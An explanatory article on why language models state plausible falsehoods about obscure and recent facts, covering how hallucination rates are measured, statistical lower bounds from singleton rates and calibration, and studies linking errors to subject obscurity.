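# Language-model errors on obscure and recent facts, and what happens when the output is sent unchecked

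## What these errors are and how they are counted

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting how a passage is likely to continue. These models run chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and companies also use them to draft emails, answer customers and prepare documents. Their prose is fluent whether or not the content is true. When a model presents a plausible false statement as fact, researchers call it a hallucination. Hallucinations typically concern niche facts, which few or no training documents state (such as a minor official's birthday or one firm's refund rule), and recent facts, which arose or changed shortly before or after the end of the model's training data. The harm a hallucination does depends largely on who sees it first. An employee who reads a draft can remove a wrong date before the message goes out, but if the software sends the message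 as unreviewed output, the customer is the first person to read it.

### Drawing words from a probability distribution

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary given the text so far, draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Thinking Machines explains in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that this drawing, called sampling, is why ChatGPT can give different results for the same question. Developers can set a parameter called temperature to zero so that the program always takes the most probable token. Even then, the company notes, the services through which developers reach these models do not reliably return the same text for the same prompt.

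In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of first author Adam Kalai and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

A model may make an error of this sort on only some attempts at a question. It might give the right refund period in nine conversations and a wrong one in the tenth, so someone who asked once would have a 90% chance of missing the error. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, accounts for this in a benchmark of data-analysis questions by giving a model credit for a question only if it answers correctly on all five separate attempts. If a model had a 90% chance of being right on each attempt, and its errors were independent, it would earn credit on about 59% of the questions.

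The same researchers later asked three chatbots, in November 2025, "What does PGGB stand for?" (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*). ChatGPT, running GPT-5, answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which it said was listed on the New York Stock Exchange and whose initials don't match. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers are false. One real expansion is PanGenome Graph Builder, genetics software developed by Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues (2024, *Building pangenome graphs*).

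ChatGPT's reply began by saying that the letters can mean different things in different contexts. It then presented a meaning it had made up as one of the most common, so the caveat did not protect the reader. Kalai and colleagues remark that a careful human assistant would have admitted not knowing or asked for more context.

### Training, cutoffs and search

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, they adjust its internal numbers until its probabilities match the patterns in an enormous body of text, which teaches it grammar, spelling and many facts. In post-training, they use further examples and feedback to turn this text predictor into an assistant, often with the specific aim of reducing hallucinations. Falsehoods in the training text explain some of the errors that remain, but not all. Kalai and colleagues proved that pretraining pushes a model towards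 false statements even when every training document is correct, particularly about facts that appear in the training text exactly once.

Because text collection has to stop at some point, each model has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. If a firm changes its prices a month after the cutoff, the model's training data will not include the new prices.

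Web retrieval is the usual remedy. The software runs a search and gives the results to the model with the question, and the model bases its answer on them. Without search or supplied documents, a model answers from memory, so any error figure should be labelled with the condition it describes. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* describes a test that scores the two conditions separately and finds that models do substantially better with search. Search still cannot supply facts that nobody has put online, such as some people's birthdays.

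When neither memory nor search yields the answer, the model can abstain by declining to answer or replying that it does not know. To abstain sensibly, it needs some measure of its uncertainty, such as a probability that a statement is true. The model is well calibrated if these probabilities match how often the statements are true. For example, about 70% of the statements to which it gives a 70% probability should be true, just as it should rain on about 70% of the days for which a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain.

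A model can be well calibrated without being truthful. Kalai and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model answers every question wrongly and assigns 0% confidence to every answer. The model is perfectly calibrated, but it always hallucinates. Good calibration helps a reader only if the reply shows the model's uncertainty or the model withholds the answer.

### Inventions, old facts, false credits and slips

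The PGGB answers are invented details, which have no basis anywhere. Outdated answers were once correct. For example, if a shop cut its refund period from 30 days to 14 after a model's cutoff, a model that answers 30 days is repeating what the shop's website correctly stated before the change.

Whether the 30-day answer counts as a hallucination depends on the definition. Some researchers define a hallucination as output that isn't grounded in the training data, which excludes this answer because an old web page supports it. The distinction makes little difference to a customer who returns a coat on day 20. Defining a hallucination as a plausible falsehood covers both cases.

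A wrong attribution credits a person or document with something that belongs elsewhere or does not exist. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year (2002, 2005 and 2007, when the correct year was 2001), and two named the wrong university, Harvard in one case and MIT in the other. These titles are also inventions, so the categories overlap. Wrong attribution still deserves its own name because a citation makes a claim look as if someone has already checked it.

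Reasoning errors fall outside the subject of niche and recent facts. For example, when asked in 2025 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, and other assistants gave answers as high as 7. The question contained all the information needed, so neither a gap in the training data nor a change in the world can explain the mistake. Kalai and colleagues attribute it to models representing text as tokens instead of letters.

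### Three ways to count

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 test questions correctly, answers 30 incorrectly and abstains on the other 10. Its error share is the number of wrong answers divided by all questions asked, or 30%. Its AA hallucination rate, named after Artificial Analysis, is the number of wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers and abstentions, which is 30/40, or 75%. Its net score is the number of right answers minus wrong answers per hundred questions, or 60 − 30 = 30. A journalist could therefore accurately report either 30% or 75% for the same test.

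The hallucination rate and the net score come from a benchmark that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced. Their instructions tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A grading model then marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Partial credit goes to answers that are accurate but at the wrong level of detail, such as 25 where the reference answer is 24.8. With *c* for correct answers, *p* for partial ones, *i* for incorrect ones and *a* for abstentions, the two formulas are:

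- AA hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- Net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The net score runs from −100 to 100. A model scores zero if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones, or if it refuses every question. In the original test, a score of zero would have placed fourth among 36 models. The score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. This equal weighting is a choice, and Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up acronym does less damage than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. If each wrong answer subtracted three points instead, the hypothetical model above would drop from 30 to −30.

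The error share equals the AA hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions the model did not get right; in the example, 75% of 40% is 30%. So you can't work out how many answers are wrong from the AA rate alone, as the table below shows. Its first three rows are invented. The last two come from applying the AA formulas to results that Kalai and colleagues obtained for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

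| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Error share | AA hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 60% | 30% | 10% | 30% | 75% | 30 |
| Invented, never abstains | 95% | 5% | 0% | 5% | 100% | 90 |
| Invented, often abstains | 10% | 30% | 60% | 30% | 33% | −20 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 76.8% | 97% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 20.8% | 25% | −4.8 |

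The hypothetical model with the worst possible AA rate, 100%, is by far the safest source in its group because it answers so many questions correctly that few are left to get wrong. Accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, is also misleading. For example, o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives more than three times as many wrong answers.

### How the headlines go wrong

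Soon after Google released Gemini 3 Flash in December 2025, headlines reported that the model had a 91% hallucination rate. The figure covers only cases in which the model lacked the answer, but many readers probably took it to mean that nine in ten of all its answers were false. VICE's *Google’s Gemini 3 Flash Is Smart, Fast, and Weirdly Dishonest* spent much of its length explaining the difference, and TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* carried a similar correction. In the same evaluation, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy of any model tested.

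Even the corrected reading is slightly imprecise, because a benchmark cannot directly establish what a model "knows". It counts a lucky guess as knowledge, and it counts every question without a fully correct answer as one the model did not know.

Professional AI writers also mix up the denominators. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It then gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, which would add up to 142% under that definition. The figures are sound, but the definition is wrong. The 88% is a share of the 46% of questions that the model did not get right, so the model answered about 40% of all questions incorrectly. Subtracting 40 from 54 gives 14, close to the net score of 13 that the article reports.

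Each of these numbers also depends on the questions asked. Jackson and colleagues tried candidate questions on models from several leading companies and used the results to keep the set difficult. They gave the models no search tools. The share of errors on such a test does not estimate how often an assistant errs on everyday requests. It is also a poor measure of errors on recent facts, since fewer than 2% of the original 6,000 questions concerned information that first became public in 2025. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis moved to a second version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 3,000 questions. The company dropped questions that models had largely mastered and added new ones, so a lower score on the new version does not mean that a model has become worse.

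All these measures count answers to single questions, but an email or a contract summary makes many claims. Artificial Analysis therefore counts hallucinations per task in a benchmark of legal work built with the legal software company Harvey. Its checkers look for statements that contradict the source documents, content credited to sources that do not contain it, and specific claims about the case with no basis in the file. A single serious hallucination reduces the task's score to zero. One reason to be this strict is that small error rates add up across a document. If a letter makes ten factual claims, and each has an independent 2% chance of being false, about 18% of such letters will contain at least one error.

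## Why facts that training data barely cover produce errors

Even a model that had perfectly memorised every birthday in its training text would have no information about a birthday the text never mentions. How often this problem arises depends on how much the text leaves out. Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but statisticians have a simple way to estimate how common they are.

### Estimating what the training text leaves out

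Under the Good-Turing estimate, the chance that the next fact you come across is new to you is about the share of your observations so far that were of facts you have seen exactly once. Alan Turing devised the method, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

A training text might contain 10,000 mentions of birthdays, of which 2,000 are singletons, meaning the person's birthday appears only once, perhaps in an obituary. The estimate is then 2,000/10,000, so about 20% of further mentions from the same sources should give a birthday that the training text does not contain.

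You can see why this works by removing each mention in turn and checking whether the other 9,999 include the same birthday. They lack it only when the removed mention is a singleton, which happens 2,000 times out of 10,000. A fresh mention should give a new birthday about as often. The supplement to Kalai and colleagues' 2026 paper gives a formula for the margin of error, which for 10,000 mentions is about five percentage points either way, with 95% confidence.

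In this argument, the number of singletons matters because it indicates how much is missing from the training data. The perfect memoriser gets all 2,000 singletons right but fails on the birthdays that never appear there.

### From missing facts to false statements

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) uses this estimate to prove a lower limit on how often pretrained models hallucinate. The limit applies to arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of *The Shining* coming out in 1977, which a model can learn only from text that states it. A model can learn the rules behind systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523, from other examples, so there is no statistical reason for it to get them wrong.

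Kalai and Vempala's example of an arbitrary fact is a post about someone eating a tuna sandwich at a particular place last Tuesday. People write many posts like this, so a program that predicts text well has to give such sentences a fair amount of probability. This is useful in a phone keyboard, which should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna". But if the program uses the same probabilities to write posts, most of the lunches it describes will be made up.

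Calibration is what connects the missing facts to the false ones. If 20% of future statements of some kind will be new, a calibrated model gives about 20% of its probability to statements that are absent from its training text. It cannot tell which of these are true, and there are far more lunches that a person did not eat than lunches that they did. Nearly all of the 20% therefore goes to falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala's bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is:

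hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

Here *n* is the number of training documents, and miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities differ from real frequencies, on a scale from 0 to 1. If half of all lunch posts were singletons, a calibrated model would hallucinate in about half of the lunch posts it wrote.

The proof assumes almost ideal conditions, in which every training document is true and contains at most one fact, the world does not change, and nobody prompts the model with a misleading question. It also assumes that the facts are "regular", meaning roughly that no unseen statement is more likely to be true than any other. Kalai and Vempala showed that nobody can prove a much higher minimum hallucination rate in general. They constructed a nearly calibrated model that memorises the training facts, otherwise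 picks unseen statements at random, and hallucinates no more often than the singleton rate.

Collecting more text might not lower the singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, the fraction of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the dataset grows. Developers also work to remove duplicate documents from training text.

The third term of the bound is negligible for lunches but a serious problem for birthdays. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong dates, so the term is 300/364, or about 82 percentage points. With a singleton rate of 20%, the 2024 bound falls below zero and gives no information.

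### Generating statements and judging them

In their 2026 *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues derived their result about birthdays from a more general one. They compared generating valid statements with judging whether a given statement is valid, which seems easier. Half of the statements to be judged are valid ones sampled from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can be used to do the judging, by accepting statements to which it assigns a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible errors and rejecting the rest.

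Their Theorem 1 links the two tasks:

error ≥ 2 × misclassification − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

- *Error* is the probability that a statement the model generates is wrong.
- *Misclassification* is the share of the test that the model gets wrong as a judge.
- |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, counting only plausible ones.
- δ is a measure of miscalibration. It compares the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts with the total probability that those statements have in the training source.

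The judge can make two kinds of mistake, and each leads to errors in what the model writes. If the judge accepts a false statement, the model must give that statement a probability above 1/|*E*|. The statement makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, so the model writes it at least twice as often as it appears in the test, which is where the factor of 2 comes from.

The judge rejects a true statement when the model gives it a probability below the threshold. A calibrated model still gives the rejected statements, true and false together, the same total probability as they have in real text. The true ones can account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that total, so the rest goes to errors.

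The bound is useful only if δ is small, which there is good reason to expect after pretraining. If the model gave the accepted statements too little total probability, multiplying all their probabilities by a factor slightly above 1 would improve its predictions. Pretraining works by making such improvements, so it should remove the gap.

The theorem also helps explain why fluent models rarely misspell words but do invent dates. Spelling follows learnable patterns. In OpenAI's announcement of the research, Kalai and colleagues compare this to sorting photos of pets. A program can learn to separate cats from dogs, but it would always make errors labeling each photo with the pet's birthday, however advanced it was.

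### Why birthdays fail and capitals do not

If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, nothing the model learned depends on it, so the date might as well have been drawn at random after training. On a test where half the proposed birthdays are true and half are false, any strategy for telling them apart therefore has an expected error of one half. For example, rejecting all 365 possible dates gets the false half right and the true half wrong, and accepting them all does the reverse.

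If 20% of birthday questions concern such people, they add 10 percentage points to the misclassification rate. Theorem 1 doubles this, giving an error rate of about 20%, the same as the singleton rate. Kalai and colleagues make this precise in Theorem 3, which holds with at least 99% probability:

error ≥ *s* − 2/*w* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *s* is the singleton rate, *N* is the number of training examples, and *w* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays *w* is 364, so the second term subtracts only about half a percentage point, compared with 82 in the 2024 bound. But the third term is much larger than in the 2024 bound. With 10,000 examples it is about 90 percentage points, so the theorem gives no information about the small example above. With 100 million examples and the same singleton rate, it shrinks to 1.5 points, and a perfectly calibrated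 model must be wrong at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model that would be wrong about 20% of the time, so the minimum error rate for calibrated models is between about 18% and 20%.

Unlike the 2024 result, Theorem 3 covers models that answer questions and training text that contains abstentions. Adding many examples of "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem, because a calibrated model copies the rate at which the text abstains. If people in the source material decline a certain question 30% of the time, the model also declines it 30% of the time, and if the training text never gave the answer, the model makes one up the other 70% of the time. Its abstentions therefore reflect what the writers did not know, but readers need the model to abstain when it has not learned the answer.

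Country capitals appear many times in any large body of text, so their singleton rate is zero and the theorem sets no minimum on errors. In practice, models rarely get them wrong. Einstein's birthday also appears many times, but the birthday of someone whose only public trace is an obituary is a singleton because it appears only once. Kalai and colleagues expect many other singletons in documents such as town meeting notes.

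A model can still make errors when the singleton rate is low. Invented references have been one of the most prominent kinds of hallucination, even though few books and articles should appear only once in the training data, since they are listed on their authors' web pages, in CVs and in other people's reference lists. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is a poor model, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same text. Kalai and Vempala similarly suspect limited capacity, since the network has to fit many other facts into the same parameters.

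Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, are an extreme case of a poor model because they choose each word based on only the previous two. To continue "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model uses only "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If both sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, no matter how often the training text repeats them.

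### Experiments with the singleton rate

Companies rarely release the data they train commercial models on, so outsiders cannot measure the singleton rate in ChatGPT's training data or use it to check the bound. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) instead trained small models and controlled how often each fact appeared in the training data.

The simplest models tested were bigram models, which choose each item in a sequence based only on the previous one. Each model learned from 10,000 film facts listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and then generated new ones. Crediting *Dune: Part Two* to Christopher Nolan instead of Denis Villeneuve would count as a hallucination. As the singleton rate (the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data) went from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose in a roughly straight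 line from about 0% to about 50%. This slower rise is consistent with the lower bound on hallucination, which subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate, because miscalibration rose too.

Miao and Kearns then deliberately made the models miscalibrated by counting some training examples an extra time. In some cases, repeating 312 of the 5,000 facts in the training set, about 6%, halved the hallucination rate while the singleton rate stayed the same. Miao and Kearns suggest that repetition makes a model overconfident about the repeated facts, so it produces them more often and less of its output comes from uncertain cases, where it cannot tell truths from plausible falsehoods.

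In a more realistic test, the researchers further trained four transformer models, the type of network behind current chatbots, on invented biographies that gave details such as each person's birth date, home town and employer. The singleton rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and lower rates again went with fewer hallucinations. In T5-Small, one of the models, with a singleton rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut the hallucination rate by roughly 40%. The model's accuracy on direct questions held steady, though it would have kept improving with ordinary training.

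The 40% figure does not apply to other designs. In two versions of GPT-2, which is closer in design to today's chatbots, the reduction was only 8–10%, and it came from repeating examples at the start of training. Repeating them at the end increased hallucinations. Whether miscalibration helps therefore depends on where the extra probability goes. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model might produce the repeated facts where they are not wanted.

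These experiments show that the predicted relationship appears when researchers control the data, but they are not an independent check on modern assistants. The models are tiny by current standards, and the reviewers for the journal that published the paper were Kalai and Vempala themselves.

### Innovation as a condition for hallucination

These bounds all subtract miscalibration, but Das and Srivastava (2026) showed in *Innovation* that bad calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination. They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it gives to statements absent from its training data. If the training data contain only truths, every hallucination is an innovation. Conversely, they proved that under assumptions similar to Kalai and Vempala's, a model that innovates at all will very probably hallucinate. If the model divides this probability among many unseen statements,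 most of the probability goes to false ones, and if the model concentrates it on one statement, that statement is almost certainly false.

Their work also fills a gap in the 2024 result. The bound given earlier relies on two regularity assumptions, that unseen statements are equally likely to be true and that they have the same expected frequency. Without the second assumption, Kalai and Vempala's error term grows with the amount of training data. With at most a million true statements and a trillion unseen statements, this weaker version of the bound no longer guarantees any hallucination once the training set passes about a million documents, which might suggest that enough data could eliminate hallucination.

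Das and Srivastava's bound requires only the first assumption and does not weaken as the training set grows. Apart from miscalibration and a tiny correction, the bound equals the missing share of facts divided by *K* + 1, where *K* is the maximum number of true statements. In the example, if 20% of the facts are missing, a calibrated model must hallucinate in at least one of every five million statements. That rate is too low to matter to anyone sending emails, but the result is useful because it shows that the rate cannot reach zero.

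Their bound in terms of innovation is much stronger. With the same numbers, there is a 99% chance that at least 99.99% of the model's new output is false. This assumes that the model cannot distinguish unseen truths from unseen falsehoods. A customer-service reply usually consists of new sentences too, but many of them rephrase or combine facts the model has learned, which the framework does not describe well.

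Das and Srivastava tested the idea by training simple models on 2,350 short customer reviews. The share of output that judges rejected rose and fell closely with the innovation rate. But the judges only decided whether a text could be a review, so the experiment is weak evidence about false facts.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

The bounds that depend on calibration describe models after pretraining alone, but the assistants people use have also been post-trained. Kalai and Vempala reproduce OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. They interpret this as a tradeoff in which post-training reduces hallucinations but worsens calibration. A singleton rate of 20% therefore does not imply that a post-trained assistant gets 20% of birthdays wrong.

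Real facts also differ from the ones in the theorems because they overlap and many are partly predictable, like the lunch of someone who eats at the same place every day. Das and Srivastava expect their conclusions to hold at least as strongly in realistic settings. Kalai and Vempala are less sure, and allow that having several facts in one document might make models less likely to hallucinate.

Despite their paper's title, Kalai and Vempala state that their result does not mean hallucination is inevitable. OpenAI's announcement also lists inevitability as a misconception, because models can abstain when uncertain. Kalai and colleagues' 2025 preprint describes a system that never hallucinates. It has a calculator and a database for answering a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and it replies "I don't know" to everything else. Theorem 1 still applies to this system,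 but its δ is large because the system abstains far more often than ordinary text does. Most of these researchers worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in whether hallucination is avoidable, but their counterexample is sound regardless.

The best-known argument that hallucination is inevitable relies on computability theory rather than singletons. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, define hallucination as any inconsistency between a model's output and that of a function that gives the correct output. They prove that no language model can learn every computable function, so a model used as a general problem solver must hallucinate on some inputs. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the inevitability but, as its title indicates, disputes its practical importance.

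Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, answering "I don't know" when the correct output is a date would seem to count as a failure, because the answer is inconsistent with the correct output. If a hallucination has to be a plausible falsehood, abstaining avoids it. The second definition is closer to what matters for a customer, who can look elsewhere after an "I don't know" but may act on a wrong date.

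A system that answers only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise abstains, is useless for most questions. A general assistant has to work out which of its possible answers are guesses. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to train models to do this, because most benchmarks give an abstention no more credit than a wrong answer.

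## How errors rise as subjects become more obscure

Outsiders cannot count the facts that appear only once in a commercial model's training data, so researchers sort subjects by a public measure of how well known they are and compare a model's errors on famous and obscure ones. Most of these comparisons find more errors on obscure subjects. A few find almost no difference, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers counted and how they asked the questions.

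### Measuring obscurity

Two studies from 2023 found that language models answer less accurately about obscure subjects. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, found that models answered more accurately about people, places and things mentioned in more training documents. Alex Mallen and colleagues, in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, measured popularity by Wikipedia page views and tested models on 14,000 questions. The models' memory was reliable only for popular subjects, and they needed retrieved documents for the rest.

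Counts of training documents match the theory most closely, but they have gaps even where the training text is public. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) used a program that links names in a text to Wikipedia articles. They had to discard every subject or name that the program never found. For one corpus, this left 4,284 of 30,560 test items. The discarded items probably included many of the most obscure subjects.

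How a name is written in the question also affects the answer. Pythia-12B, an open model, correctly gave Stan Coveleski's occupation as baseball player, but answered "actor" when the question spelled his name "Covaleski". In a preliminary test, the model gave inconsistent results on about 24% of question pairs that differed only in how the name was written. A customer who misspells a product's name may therefore get worse answers than a benchmark that uses official names would suggest.

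A count of mentions can also overstate how often the training text gives a particular fact. A footballer might appear in thousands of match reports, only one of which includes his date of birth. To avoid this problem, *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts individual facts in the training text.

Page views are easy to collect, but they measure readers' interest, not how much has been written about a subject. They also vary by language. *The Chronicles of RIDIC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation between English and Chinese page views of 0.62 for rivers but only 0.16 for natural disasters. Some researchers count links between Wikipedia articles, or statements in Wikidata, a database of facts. Wikidata lists more than 400,000 rivers, but fewer than 10% have a Wikipedia article. Braslavski and colleagues suspect that most of the entries came from bulk imports, so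 a river can have an entry even if hardly anyone has written about it.

Even studies that use page views set different thresholds for obscurity. Braslavski and colleagues divided subjects into three tiers that each received a third of all views, while *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) classed subjects with fewer than 1,000 views a month as obscure. Error rates for "obscure subjects" are therefore not comparable between these studies. Wherever the threshold is set, far more subjects are obscure than famous. *LMEnt* (2025) counted 7.3 million subjects in a training corpus, and only about 13,000 had more than 1,000 hyperlinks.

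### Long answers, references and a biography

Braslavski and colleagues asked GPT-5 and two small open models to write about each of 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. The most popular tier included the Yangtze and the Honda CR-V, and the least popular included the River Yare and the Renault Avantime. Another language model split each answer into short factual claims, typically 25 to 30, and looked for support in the subject's Wikipedia article. Factual precision is the share of claims it found support for. The table gives GPT-5's results in English, first with only the subject's article as evidence and then with Wikipedia search results added.

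| Subject | Evidence | Well known | Middle tier | Obscure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | Own article | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Rivers | With search results | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Disasters | Own article | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Disasters | With search results | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Cars | Own article | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Cars | With search results | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

The smaller models did worse. Llama 3 8B's precision on rivers, for example, fell from 0.58 to 0.25.

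A claim that an article doesn't support may still be true, since articles on obscure subjects tend to be short. When the checker had only the article on Tropical Storm Edouard, it rejected GPT-5's claim that the storm brought heavy rainfall, but it accepted the claim when it also had search results.

With the wider evidence, the gap between well-known and obscure subjects roughly halved, mainly because GPT-5's scores on well-known subjects fell by 0.08 to 0.12. Its scores on obscure subjects hardly moved, so the narrowing doesn't show that thin articles had caused half of the original gap. Extra evidence cannot make a true claim false, so the scores on well-known subjects probably fell because the checker, which is given only the five best-matching passages for each claim, sometimes got less useful ones from the larger pool. The true size of the gap is therefore uncertain.

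River lengths are simpler to check because a program can compare the numbers directly with Wikidata. GPT-5's root-mean-square error, a kind of average that gives large mistakes extra weight, was 51 km for well-known rivers and 99 km for obscure ones, even though the obscure rivers are generally shorter. Wikidata also contains errors. At the time of the study, it listed the Chicago River as 1.6 miles long, while Wikipedia listed it as 156 miles.

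Even the most obscure subjects in this test are better known than most things a business writes about. Braslavski and colleagues left out subjects with very short articles because there would have been nothing to check the answers against, and a minor official or a local firm often has no article at all.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested academic references instead. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, ranging from climate change, with about 1.2 million scholarly works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. Each reference received a score from 0 to 1 for the accuracy of its details and its relevance to the topic. In 37 of the 38 models, scores tended to be higher on topics with more works. For 16 open models of known size, they fitted this formula:

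quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

Here *P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula predicts a score of 0.58 on climate change and 0.15 on rural school dropout. With 405 billion parameters, the predicted scores rise to 0.81 and 0.35. The formula accounts for about 60% of the variation in scores.

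The number of works on a topic is only a rough guide to how often any one of them appears in training text, because a bigger field also has more works to remember. A work's own citation count is a closer guide. In 81 references to real papers, *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) found a correlation of 0.75 between the logarithm of a paper's citation count and how faithfully a model reproduced its details. Smith and colleagues found a similar pattern across model sizes. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

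DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest average score of the 38 models, 0.85. Its scores across the 24 topics had almost no correlation with the number of works on each topic (0.02), but it scored 0.90 on climate change and only 0.43 on rural school dropout. When a model does well on most topics, the correlation can be near zero even if its scores drop steeply on the rarest ones.

Matthew Smith co-founded the service that checked the references, which gives him a financial interest in it. His four co-authors tested the service without using his ratings. In their test, its results matched those of human reviewers 94.4% of the time, and it never classified a fabricated reference as real.

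People can check a model's claims about themselves from their own knowledge. In *MonperrusBench*, software researcher Monperrus (2026) asked models for a "biography of Martin Monperrus" and marked the replies himself. Of the 33 models in his results, 13 made no factual errors, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro Preview made four errors and Grok 4 made nine, including crediting him with awards he had never won. Several models were off by one year on the date of his doctorate, a mistake few readers would notice.

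These error counts favour models that write little. GPT-5-nano wrote the shortest reply and made no errors, while gpt-oss-20b wrote one about eight times as long and made at least ten. Monperrus considers himself representative of people who are not celebrities, but an academic with many publications leaves behind far more text than most people. The test shows that some models can write about a little-known person without inventing anything, but it cannot show whether errors rise with obscurity, because it has only one subject and no famous person for comparison.

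### Concepts that do not exist

Researchers often lack a reliable answer key for very rare subjects. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) instead asked about things that do not exist. They recombined parts of real names and terms into new ones, such as "levamisole dermatitis" and "Delta Air train crash", and kept the 62,411 that appeared nowhere in a corpus of 3.4 billion documents. Any reply that supplies information about one of these counts as a hallucination.

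Gemini 3.6 Flash treated invented terms as real about 6% of the time when asked whether they existed, but 42% of the time when asked what they meant. Gemma 3 12B also accepted a mistaken premise when asked where the Delta Air train crash happened, placing it in North Tarrytown, New York. Few customers begin by asking whether a thing exists, so the 42% figure is probably the better guide to how models handle a mistaken premise in an ordinary message.

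Jung and Gonen also tested real concepts to find out whether invented concepts are a good stand-in for rare ones. Rare concepts appeared at most 15 times in the corpus and common ones at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and concept set, abstention rates for invented concepts had a correlation of 0.78 with those for rare concepts, but only 0.31 with those for common ones.

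This is good evidence that models decide whether to answer in similar ways for invented and rare concepts. But 42% is not an error rate for rare concepts, because the model will sometimes get the meaning of a real term right. Jung and Gonen also inspected 64 abstentions by hand and found that 11 contained false information about something else. For example, Mistral 7B replied that the Delta crash was not widely known, then made up a different collision in Los Angeles.

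### Medical codes and pairs of scientists

Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, found almost no link between rarity and hallucination. They gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 phrases from hospital discharge summaries and asked for the matching codes in SNOMED CT, a catalogue that assigns a number to each clinical concept. Between 14% and 19% of the models' codes did not exist. The correlation between a concept's frequency and the rate of nonexistent codes was −0.04. Some of the worst results were for abbreviations of routine blood tests, such as MCV and RDW.

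However, the frequencies came from 100,000 discharge summaries, not from training text. Doctors often write "MCV" but have little reason to write its SNOMED number, so the number the model needs may be rare even though the concept is common. The codes suggest that the models were making up digits. A SNOMED code ends in a check digit calculated from the digits before it, and in most of the tests this digit was wrong in more than 99% of the malformed codes.

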